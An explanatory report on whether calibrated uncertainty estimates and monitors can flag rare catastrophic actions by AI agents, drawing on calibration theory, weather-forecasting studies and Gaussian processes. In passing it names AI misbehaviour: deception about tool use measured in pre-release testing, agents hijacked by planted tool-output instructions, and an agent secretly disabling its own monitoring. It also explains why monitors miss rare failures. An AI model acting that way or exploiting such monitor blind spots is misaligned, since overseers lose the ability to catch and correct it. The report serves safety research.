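# Can learned uncertainty estimates be trusted to flag rare catastrophic AI behaviour?

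## What is asked of an uncertainty estimate when failures are rare?

A learned uncertainty estimate is a trained model's measure of how uncertain its prediction is, given as a probability, a variance, or an interval that should contain the true value. The most familiar kind uses scores that a model already computes. An image classifier gives every label it knows a score between zero and one, and people read the highest score as its confidence. Researchers have also built methods mainly to estimate uncertainty. A Gaussian process treats an unknown function as random and gives a normal distribution for its value at each input. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task, and the disagreement between them is used as the measure of uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead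 of one fixed setting, and it averages its predictions over that distribution.

Engineers want uncertainty estimates so that a system can hold back when it is unsure. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera network has low confidence about whether an obstacle lies ahead. The car should then rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake. People hope to use uncertainty estimates in a similar way for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and web browsers. An estimate might help stop a harmful action in time, or help a developer judge how likely such actions are. But the worst actions are hopefully so rare that tests hardly ever contain one, and a test without failures provides little evidence of whether the estimate is accurate.

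### Two sources of doubt

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. In the paper's examples, even the best possible model of a coin toss gives heads a probability of one half, and someone who knows no Swahili gives the same probability that "kichwa" means head rather than tail, though a dictionary would settle the question. A single probability therefore does not show which kind of uncertainty is present.

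The boundary is less firm than the example suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its input features. For example, two classes that overlap heavily on one measurement may separate cleanly with a second.

For rare failures, the epistemic part of uncertainty probably matters more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a self-driving car accident that killed the driver in extremely rare circumstances, the first such death after 130 million miles of testing. The accident reflects how little data the car's makers had about that situation, rather than chance, and a useful estimate would have shown high uncertainty at that moment.

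### Calibration

An estimate is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events occur. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as P(prediction correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* between zero and one.

To check it, a tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence and works out the share of correct predictions in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

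ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 80 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 64 are correct, and 20 at confidence 0.6, of which 12 are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, takes the worst bin alone and comes to 0.1.

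In 2017 the same group found that the accurate deep networks of the time were badly overconfident, more so than a small network of an older design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), however, reports that some later families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. The measurement also has weaknesses. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the ECE changes with the choice of bins, and that a model calibrated on familiar data can be confidently wrong when the inputs in use differ from those in testing, which is called a distribution shift.

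Calibration is also a weaker requirement than people tend to assume. Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2022) prove in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* that a procedure that ignores its data and returns its prior unchanged can count as calibrated. Similarly, suppose one AI action in a million is catastrophic, and a monitor assigns every action a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe. The monitor is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which action to stop.

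Such a monitor lacks discrimination, the ability to give bad cases higher scores than good ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In current systems, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models as agents and had each rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer service but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

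### An alarm and a failure rate

People use uncertainty estimates to raise an alarm about a particular input or action, and also to predict how often a system will fail. The constant monitor fails at the first job but does the second perfectly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar distinction for medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable her own test result is and the test's average reliability is little help to her. A company deciding whether to release a model does need the average, taken over all the uses the model will meet.

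The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives notation for both the alarm and the failure rate. Let M(x) be the action a model proposes for input x, and let C be a catastrophe detector that returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. The alarm computes C(M(x)) for a single action. The failure rate is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for x drawn from an input distribution D. The Center assumes for the sake of argument that C exists, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a detector with the properties it needs.

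Both jobs depend on the tail, the part of a distribution that holds its rare, extreme values, but in different ways. For an alarm, the order of the scores matters most. Catastrophic actions have to score above nearly all harmless ones, but if every score is ten times too high, an operator can raise the threshold to match and flag the same actions. Harmless actions are so numerous that even if only a small fraction of them score high, the false alarms will far outnumber the real cases. Using uncertainty as an alarm also assumes that catastrophes happen where the model is uncertain, though a system can take a harmful action with high confidence.

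To estimate a failure rate, an uncertainty estimate must get the absolute probability of failure right overall, but it doesn't have to identify which actions would fail. Averaging calibrated probabilities over all inputs would give the rate, but a few inputs may carry almost all of the risk, and a sample can easily miss them. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a 10% chance of causing disaster and the rest have none. The overall rate is one in a million, and a test on 1,000 random prompts has about a 99% chance of missing every dangerous prompt.

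OpenAI has tried the second job at scale. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes replaying past conversations with an unreleased model and counting the undesired responses. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 from the rates after release, which is good for a quantity that varies over orders of magnitude. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for one form of deception about tool use, when the actual rate was 35.2, according to the full paper on the method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. These misbehaviours were fairly common, and OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

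### What a low base rate does to an alarm

When catastrophic actions are rare, even a detector that looks excellent can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99% of catastrophic actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. If one action in a million is catastrophic, then over a billion actions it flags 990 of the 1,000 catastrophic ones and about a million harmless ones, which is about 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

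The general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are true, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the share of cases that are bad, TPR the share of bad cases flagged and FPR the share of good cases flagged. Catching all the catastrophes instead of 99% of them would barely change the result. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

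Published tests of agent monitors rarely expose this problem because they contain so many bad cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then calculated how detectors would perform if 2% of an agent's sessions were hijacked by instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) contains the same kind of calculation for failed runs. Precision was 0.97 or above when 87% of the test runs were failures, but it falls sharply at realistic failure rates.

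| Detector | Share of bad cases | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained hijack detector, AUROC 0.879 (Abbasi and colleagues) | 2% | 0.076 | 12 |
| Released language-model monitor, AUROC 0.930 (Abbasi and colleagues) | 2% | 0.096 | 9 |
| Failure detector at 10% false positives (*Structural Baselines*) | 5% | 0.25 | 3 |
| The same failure detector | 1% | 0.06 | 16 |
| Worked example above | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 1,010 |

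Precision depends on the kind of harmless case as well as the number. In the first row, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 when Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks.

An alarm can still be useful. In the worked example, a flagged action has roughly a one in a thousand chance of being catastrophic, compared with one in a million for an average action. A calibrated estimate for a flagged action would therefore be about 0.1%, and an operator who waits for it to pass 50% will wait too long. A second check on the flagged actions may be practical, depending on how much work each alarm creates. If a person spends one minute on each, the million false alarms take about 2,000 eight-hour working days. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9%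 of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors fell on safe runs, and warns that repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond to the next one.

The example detector's 0.1% false alarm rate is also easier to measure than its 99% detection rate. Harmless actions are abundant, so a developer can measure the false alarm rate quite precisely. Measuring the detection rate requires a collection of catastrophic actions, and none exists for the failures that matter most. A developer has to stage those failures and hope that real ones get similar scores.

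### Scale, and failures that must not happen once

A one-in-a-million failure would hardly matter in a system that people used a thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's replay study used about 1.3 million conversations, which is very large for a test. A million samples would still have only about a one in ten chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, while a billion conversations would contain about a hundred such failures.

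*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries times the probability of failure per query. Two models can therefore get the same test result but produce very different numbers of failures in use. If one fails once in 10,000 queries and the other once in a million, both will probably pass a 1,000-query test without failing. Over a billion queries, the first would fail about 100,000 times and the second about 1,000 times.

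Whether 1,000 failures is tolerable depends on what they are. The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, not even once, and this report uses the word in the same sense. Averages are a poor guide to such failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

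The definition makes both jobs much harder. The detector in the worked example misses ten catastrophic actions in every billion, when even one is unacceptable. As for the rate, the failure probability per action must be about one in a hundred billion to keep the chance of any catastrophe over a billion independent actions down to 1%. Supporting such a figure would take a discouraging amount of failure-free testing, which requires a separate calculation.

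Rarity also rules out the usual way of fixing a bad estimate. A spam filter makes mistakes every day, and its engineers use them to adjust its scores. The recalibration methods that Guo and colleagues compare similarly need a held-out set of cases with known outcomes, drawn from the same distribution as future cases. If things go well, that set will contain no catastrophic failures. The estimate therefore has to be accurate about such failures before any have been observed, and that accuracy must come from the model's assumptions or from milder and staged failures used as substitutes.

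## Can a forecast be calibrated overall and still be wrong about extremes?

Expected calibration error hardly changes when a model gives a rare failure no probability. Suppose one input in a million makes a system fail, and a model gives every input a failure probability of zero. All its predictions fall in one bin, where the true failure frequency is 0.000001, so its calibration error is one millionth. A model that gave every input a probability of three in a million would be far more useful, but its calibration error would be two millionths.

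Expected calibration error averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, but relative error matters more for rare failures. A developer who expects one failure per billion uses and gets a thousand has a serious problem, though both rates look like zero on a reliability diagram. Much of the work on calibration for extremes comes from weather forecasting, where extremes are damaging and there are long records of them.

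### Calibration beyond a threshold

A full weather forecast of a quantity such as wind speed is a probability distribution over its possible values. Let F(y) be the forecast probability of an outcome of y or less. Once the real outcome Y is known, a tester can compute the probability integral transform (PIT), Z = F(Y), which is the percentile of the forecast where the outcome landed. If the forecasts are calibrated, Z is uniform between 0 and 1, so a tenth of outcomes land above the forecast's 90th percentile, a tenth land below its 10th, and a histogram of the PIT values is flat.

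The histogram pools all outcomes, and nearly all of them are ordinary. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, therefore look only at outcomes above a high threshold t, and set two conditions. The first is about how often such outcomes occur:

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1

The numerator is the true probability of exceeding the threshold t, and the denominator is the average probability the forecasts gave it. The arrow means the occurrence ratio must approach 1 as t rises towards the largest possible outcome. A tester estimates the ratio by dividing the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities. If the forecasts give a 2% chance of a gale on each of 1,000 days, the expected number of gales is 20. If 30 occur, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecasts are too low.

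The second condition is about severity, meaning how far outcomes go beyond the threshold once they have passed it. It uses the forecast's excess distribution:

Fₜ(x) = [F(t + x) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

Suppose a forecast gives a 2% chance of wind above 12.5 metres per second and a 0.5% chance of wind above 15. Then Fₜ(2.5) = (0.995 − 0.98) / 0.02 = 0.75, so if the wind does pass 12.5, the forecast gives a 75% chance that it stays below 15. The tester computes Zₜ = Fₜ(Y − t) for every outcome above the threshold, and these excess PIT values should again be uniform:

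P(Zₜ ≤ u | Y > t) → u, for every u between 0 and 1

The comparison uses percentiles because using a fixed distance past the threshold can hide differences between the tails. Suppose we compared the true and forecast chances that an outcome already past the threshold exceeds it by more than, say, 5 units. As the threshold rises, both chances approach 1 if both tails are heavy and 0 if both are very light, so the gap between them vanishes even when the tails are very different.

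Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose a forecast gives every outcome beyond some point a thousandth of its true probability. The factor cancels out of the excess distribution, so the severity condition holds even though the forecast understates how often such outcomes occur by a factor of 1,000.

Allen and colleagues illustrate the opposite, less obvious failure with a "misinformed forecaster". Each day has its own hazard level, which sets how large that day's outcome is likely to be. The forecaster knows how hazard levels vary in general but not today's level, so draws one at random and issues the forecast that would suit it. On average, the forecasts give exactly the right probability of passing any threshold, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But extreme outcomes come mostly on high-hazard days, when the forecaster has usually drawn a lower level. As the threshold rises, nearly every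 excess PIT value moves towards 1, meaning the outcomes are far worse than the forecasts allowed for.

Nobody can observe the limit in practice, so a tester has to choose a threshold high enough to count as the tail but low enough to leave some data above it. A catastrophe that either happens or doesn't has no severity to check, so only the occurrence condition remains.

### A forecaster who passes the usual test

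A forecaster can pass the ordinary PIT test and fail badly in the tail. In one example from Allen and colleagues, the true outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, but the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 and a uniform distribution from 0 to 2. Both forecasts are wrong. An outcome y has a PIT value of (y + 1)/2 under the first, which is always in the upper half of the range, and y/2 under the second, which is always in the lower half. Over many forecasts the PIT values spread evenly across the whole range, so the histogram is flat and the forecaster counts as calibrated.

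The errors don't cancel near the top of the range. For an outcome above 0.9, the first forecast gives a probability of 5% and the second gives 55%, so the average is 30% when the truth is 10%. The same calculation at other thresholds gives:

| Threshold | True chance of exceeding it | Average forecast chance | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
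| 0.99 | 1% | 25.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 25.05% | 0.004 |

The forecaster is exactly right at the midpoint, but its relative error grows further out. The severity condition also fails. In the half of cases where the forecast extends to 2, outcomes just above the threshold always look mild, and their excess PIT values cluster near zero.

A stricter kind of calibration, called auto-calibration, would rule this out. It requires that outcomes follow a given distribution across all the occasions when the forecaster issues it. Allen and colleagues prove that a forecast that meets this requirement is also calibrated in the tail. Guo and colleagues set a similarly strict condition for calibration. A model that met it exactly for failure probabilities would also be right about one-in-a-million risks. But testers can't check whether a model meets the condition exactly, and a small average gap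 or a flat histogram is a much weaker finding.

Tail calibration can also hide errors. A forecaster who ignores the day's conditions and always predicts the long-run distribution of outcomes is calibrated in the tail, much like the monitor that gave every action the same probability. Allen and colleagues detect such forecasters by grouping cases using information available beforehand and repeating the tail checks within each group. In their simulation of a million cases, the long-run forecaster passed the checks overall but failed them within the groups. For an AI agent, the groups might be types of task or levels of access.

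### Why training scores say little about the tail

Developers usually train a forecasting model to minimise a score, a number that measures how well a forecast distribution fits the outcome. Lower is better here. A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution. The logarithmic score is proper, and minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. Weather forecasters more often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

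CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper score can reliably distinguish the right tail from a wrong one. For any true distribution G and any margin, however small, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score within that margin of the best possible, as long as the set of possible forecasts includes one with a heavier tail than G.

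The proof is short. Let H be a distribution with a heavier tail than G, and mix a small share λ of it into the truth:

F_λ = (1 − λ)G + λH

Far enough out, H accounts for nearly all of the mixture's probability, however small λ is, so the mixture has the wrong tail. Now write S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when outcomes follow B. For any proper score,

|S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G)| ≤ λ / (1 − λ) · [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

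The bracket is a fixed number, so the difference in score shrinks to nothing as λ does.

Suppose the true chance of an outcome above x is e⁻ˣ, and the forecast is a mixture of 99% the true distribution and 1% a distribution for which that chance is 1/(1 + x/2)². The true chance of an outcome above 20 is about two in a billion, but the forecast puts it at about 83 in a million, which is 40,000 times too high. The expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, is 0.5 for the true distribution and only about 0.000006 higher for the forecast, a difference of about one part in 100,000. If the mixture is instead the truth and the forecast is e⁻ˣ, the forecast understates the chance of an outcome above 20 by a factor of 40,000, and the expected CRPS is worse by the same small amount.

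The true distribution still has the best expected score, so with unlimited data it would score best, but a test of realistic size can't detect such a small difference. Scores that put extra weight on outcomes above a threshold have the same limitation, because the theorem covers every proper score. Using many scores at once doesn't help much either. Allen and colleagues prove that if a collection of scores always detected a tail that was too heavy, its worst-case penalty for a tail that was too light would be infinite, however slight the error, so it couldn't rank two imperfect forecasts.

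The theorem concerns properties of the extreme tail, such as its rate of decay or the largest possible outcome. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often want something less extreme, such as a high percentile, for which suitable scores exist. The probability of a specified failure can also be scored, for example with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. But if the true rate is one in a million, the expected Brier score for a forecast of zero is only 10⁻¹² worse than for the correct forecast. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses proper scores to evaluate neural networks that predict from tables of data, acknowledges that small differences in score need not mean similar tails, and that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

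A model trained on such a score therefore gets very little information about its far tail. Training would still recover the tail if the data were unlimited and the family of models included the true distribution. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that in practice the data are finite and the family usually doesn't include the true distribution. The tail then depends largely on chance and on the distribution shape the designer chose.

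### Wind at 124 British weather stations

Wessel and colleagues tested how much difference chance makes. They trained statistical models to correct the UK Met Office's physics-based forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 weather stations. They used data from April 2019 to December 2020 for training and from January 2021 to March 2022 for testing. They counted wind above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of observations, as extreme.

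The study compared three kinds of model, all trained on the CRPS. The simplest assumes that wind speed follows a normal distribution cut off at zero, with a centre and spread that depend linearly on the physics forecast. The second uses the same distribution, but a neural network sets the centre and spread. The third is a generative network that assumes no particular distribution and produces 250 sample wind speeds for each forecast.

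The researchers trained the second kind 100 times, varying only the random starting weights and the randomness in the training algorithm. All 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and were well calibrated overall, but above the threshold some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly wrong. Someone choosing among them by CRPS or overall calibration would have had little idea how well their choice was calibrated above the threshold.

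The generative networks did no better, although they are more flexible than a normal distribution, which is a poor choice for extremes. Their tail calibration also varied widely between runs, and all 100 were miscalibrated in the tail. About one observation in 40 passed the threshold, so these events were not especially rare and the networks had plenty of examples to learn from.

Next the researchers tried to improve calibration in the tails by changing the training loss. One method adds a penalty for tail miscalibration in both occurrence and severity. The other adds a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution above 12.5 metres per second. The table shows results on the test data at one penalty strength, where positive numbers mean improvement. The figures for the neural and generative networks are based on averages over 100 runs.

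| Model | Added to the loss | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| Linear | Weighted score | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |
| Generative network | Weighted score | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |

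The first row makes the trade-off look worse than it is, because each percentage is relative to a different starting error. The linear model was well calibrated overall, so its overall error was small, but its tail error was large. Suppose the overall error was 0.01 and the tail error 0.10 (made-up numbers). A 187% worsening would add about 0.019 to the overall error, and a 65% improvement would cut the tail error by 0.065. Wessel and colleagues confirm that the tail improved by more than the overall error worsened in absolute terms.

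There is still a real downside, and the tail penalty isn't reliable. For the neural networks, it helped most where the tail forecasts had been worst, but it sometimes did harm where they were already reasonable, and the average gain was only 2%. The weighted score performed well more consistently. This is consistent with the theorem about proper scores, which concerns what a score can guarantee in the limit. A weighted score can still help at a threshold that thousands of observations have exceeded.

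The researchers also tried penalising ordinary miscalibration, which improved the neural networks' overall calibration by 41% but made their tail calibration 59% worse. A developer who recalibrates a model on its everyday mistakes could therefore worsen its estimates of the most severe ones without the usual tests showing it.

None of these repairs can work without extreme events in the training data. Wessel and colleagues wanted to use higher thresholds but didn't have enough data. For a failure that has never occurred, there would be no examples to apply the tail penalty to.

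### Rain in central Europe

The choice of distribution can matter as much as chance. Allen and colleagues compared forecasts of the next day's rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecast and observation from 2017 and 2018. The forecasts were based on an ensemble of 51 physics simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), each a possible version of the next day's weather. If these simulations are treated as the only possible outcomes, any amount above the wettest one gets zero probability, which is the same mistake as in the zero-probability model at the start of this section.

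The researchers turned the ensemble into two sets of smooth forecasts. One used a logistic distribution, a common choice for rain. The other used a generalised extreme value distribution, which comes from the statistics of maxima and allows for heavier tails. Both sets were reasonably well calibrated overall, and the logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1% better. But at 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles, the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated because their tails were too light. The extreme value forecasts were much better calibrated at those thresholds.

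Choosing by score would have meant choosing a forecast with the wrong tail. A statistical test of severity rejected even the better forecasts at 5 and 10 millimetres, but not at 15. At 15 millimetres, a test of how often such rain occurred gave them a p-value of 0.04. All the other methods failed both tests at 10 and 15 millimetres, with p-values of practically zero.

### Records and cyclones

The wind and rain models were small and corrected forecasts from a physics simulation. In the past few years, large neural networks trained on decades of weather data have begun to replace the simulation itself, and they often beat it on average. These networks are a closer match to the problem of unprecedented AI failures when they have to forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data.

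In the first large test of AI weather models on record-breaking extremes, the models did worse than ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). The test covered thousands of record hot, cold and windy events (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). The AI models underestimated both how often records would be broken and by how much. In its announcement of the study, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) listed remedies including adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining AI with physics.

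However, the study covered only deterministic models, which give a single value and no probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026) that the comparison was unfair. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the worst case. A single run of a physics model instead simulates one possible outcome, which can be extreme.

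They instead tested GenCast and FGN, two Google DeepMind models that produce ensembles of forecasts, on temperatures over all land in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. The occurrence ratios below are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

| Forecast | Occurrence ratio for records | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
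|---|---|---|
| FGN | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| Physics ensemble | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble with statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% |

The two AI models were close to calibrated on how often records occurred, and their severity forecasts were also reliable. The physics ensemble gave records too little probability. The corrected ensemble missed few records, but only because it forecast about 1.4 for every one that occurred. The AI models' results are good evidence that a learned model can be calibrated on events beyond a local record, and they weaken any general claim that learned uncertainty estimates must fail for extreme events.

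It is less clear how far the result extends. A record for London may be an ordinary summer day in Madrid, so a model trained on global data has many examples of similar heat in its training set. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation beyond the training data. The records are also not extremely rare. Each old maximum is the highest of about 1,170 values (39 years of one month's days at one hour), so even in a stable climate about one in 1,200 new values would exceed it.

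It was also hard to establish which records had occurred, because two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather differed. One had about 623,000 record cases and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 cases appeared in both. The AI models clearly beat the physics ensemble on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. The AI models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of all records there were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

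Storms are harder to forecast than heat. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested GenCast, FGN and a third AI model, FourCastNet 3, on 178 tropical cyclones. The AI models predicted storm paths well. In 2025, FGN gave better location forecasts than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared. But FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds for much of the forecast period, and their ensembles still had calibration errors. On storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS around the cyclones than FourCastNet 3 but a larger error in peak wind, so a better aggregate score again did not mean better forecasts of the extremes.

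The selection of cases also limits this test. Chalumeau and colleagues started from cyclones known to have formed, so they couldn't check whether the models gave the right probability of a cyclone forming. That would require forecasts for the many occasions when no cyclone formed. A collection of known AI failures has the same limitation. We can use it to check whether an uncertainty estimate was high before each failure, but not how often it was high when nothing went wrong.

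The most direct test of extrapolation is to remove the extremes from the training data, retrain the model, and check whether it can still forecast them. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues recommend such experiments and cite 2025 work by Sun and colleagues as an example. Chalumeau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, on cyclones outside the training distribution, among the work that exposed substantial shortcomings in AI forecasts of severe storms. They say such findings raised the concern that AI forecasts succeed mainly in conditions well represented in the training data.

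### From weather to AI systems

The coin-tossing example and the theorem about proper scores are not specific to weather forecasting, so they apply directly to AI systems. Whatever a model is predicting, a low calibration error or a good average score for its stated probabilities is no evidence about failures that occur one time in a million.

The experiments transfer less well to networks that monitor AI agents. They show that identical training can produce very different tails, and there is no obvious reason why these networks would avoid the problem, but the size of the effect and the best fix could be quite different. The encouraging result for heat records is even harder to transfer, because the researchers could only establish it by comparing forecasts with hundreds of thousands of record cases. The models' good average scores alone could not show whether their forecasts of records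 were also good.

Checking calibration at the extremes takes a lot of data. To estimate an occurrence ratio to within about 20%, a tester needs around 100 independent events above the threshold. That takes about 4,000 observations for wind above 12.5 metres per second, and about 100 million for a failure that occurs once in a million actions. OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations would probably contain one or two such failures.

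Weather also has a natural scale of severity. A strong storm and a very strong storm differ in wind speed but obey the same physics, so forecasters have some reason to extend what they learn from the first to the second. Some AI failures may have a similar scale. An agent that mistakenly deletes files could delete ten or ten million, and a developer could apply the severity condition to the number of files deleted. Other failures may have no milder version. For example, it is hard to identify a smaller failure that a developer could use to estimate how often an agent will secretly disable its own monitoring.

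Finally, the atmosphere changes slowly and doesn't react to forecasts, whereas developers replace their AI models every few months. One model's record of failures may be of little use for predicting the next one's. Users also search deliberately for inputs that make a model misbehave and share the ones that work, so an occurrence ratio measured before release could be accurate at first and badly out of date a week later.

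## What can a Gaussian process say about events outside its data?

A Gaussian process can give a failure probability even when its data contain no failures. It predicts a number, such as the stress in a beam, and a failure is any value past a chosen threshold. The prediction combines the observed values with assumptions the designer made beforehand, and those assumptions matter more the further an input lies from the data.

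### From kernel to posterior

The designer starts with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the output before any data arrive, and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the similarity between outputs fades as their inputs get farther apart. The kernel and a mean function, usually zero, make up the prior. With a zero mean function, the output at every input has a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

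Conditioning on n observed values y gives the posterior, which is again normal at every input, with this mean and variance:

m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ₀²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ₀²I)⁻¹ kₓ

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, and kₓ is the list of kernel values between x and each observed input. The measurement noise has variance σ₀², and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the observations.

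Suppose there is one noise-free observation, a value of 2 at x = 0, and s and ℓ are both 1. The formulas reduce to m(x) = 2 · exp(−x²/2) and σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²). If any output above 3 counts as a failure, the model gives:

| Distance from the observation | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.2% |
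| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13% |

The last row is the prior, because the observation has no influence at that distance. The 0.13% follows entirely from the choice of s. With s = 2 it would be 6.7%, about 50 times higher.

Sorokin and Rao (2023) note in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* that the posterior variance depends on where the observations lie, not on their values. Changing an observation from 2 to 200 would leave every standard deviation in the table unchanged. In practice, designers usually fit s and ℓ to the data, so a surprising value can still affect the variance. But the fitted settings apply everywhere, so the model doesn't become especially uncertain near that value. Far from the data, it assumes that the output varies about as much as it did in the region already explored.

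An event can also be outside the data while lying between two observations. If the model above were given observations of 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, its standard deviation halfway between them would be only 0.17. A failure at that point would need an output 17 standard deviations above the mean, to which the model assigns a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. It would assign the same probability even if the true function had a narrow spike there that caused a failure.

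### Reading off a failure probability

Sorokin and Rao define failure as an output of zero or more, which gives the failure probability at input x as

p(x) = Φ(m(x) / σ(x))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a threshold t other than zero, Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, write it as 1 − Φ((t − m(x)) / σ(x)), the formula behind the last column of the table.

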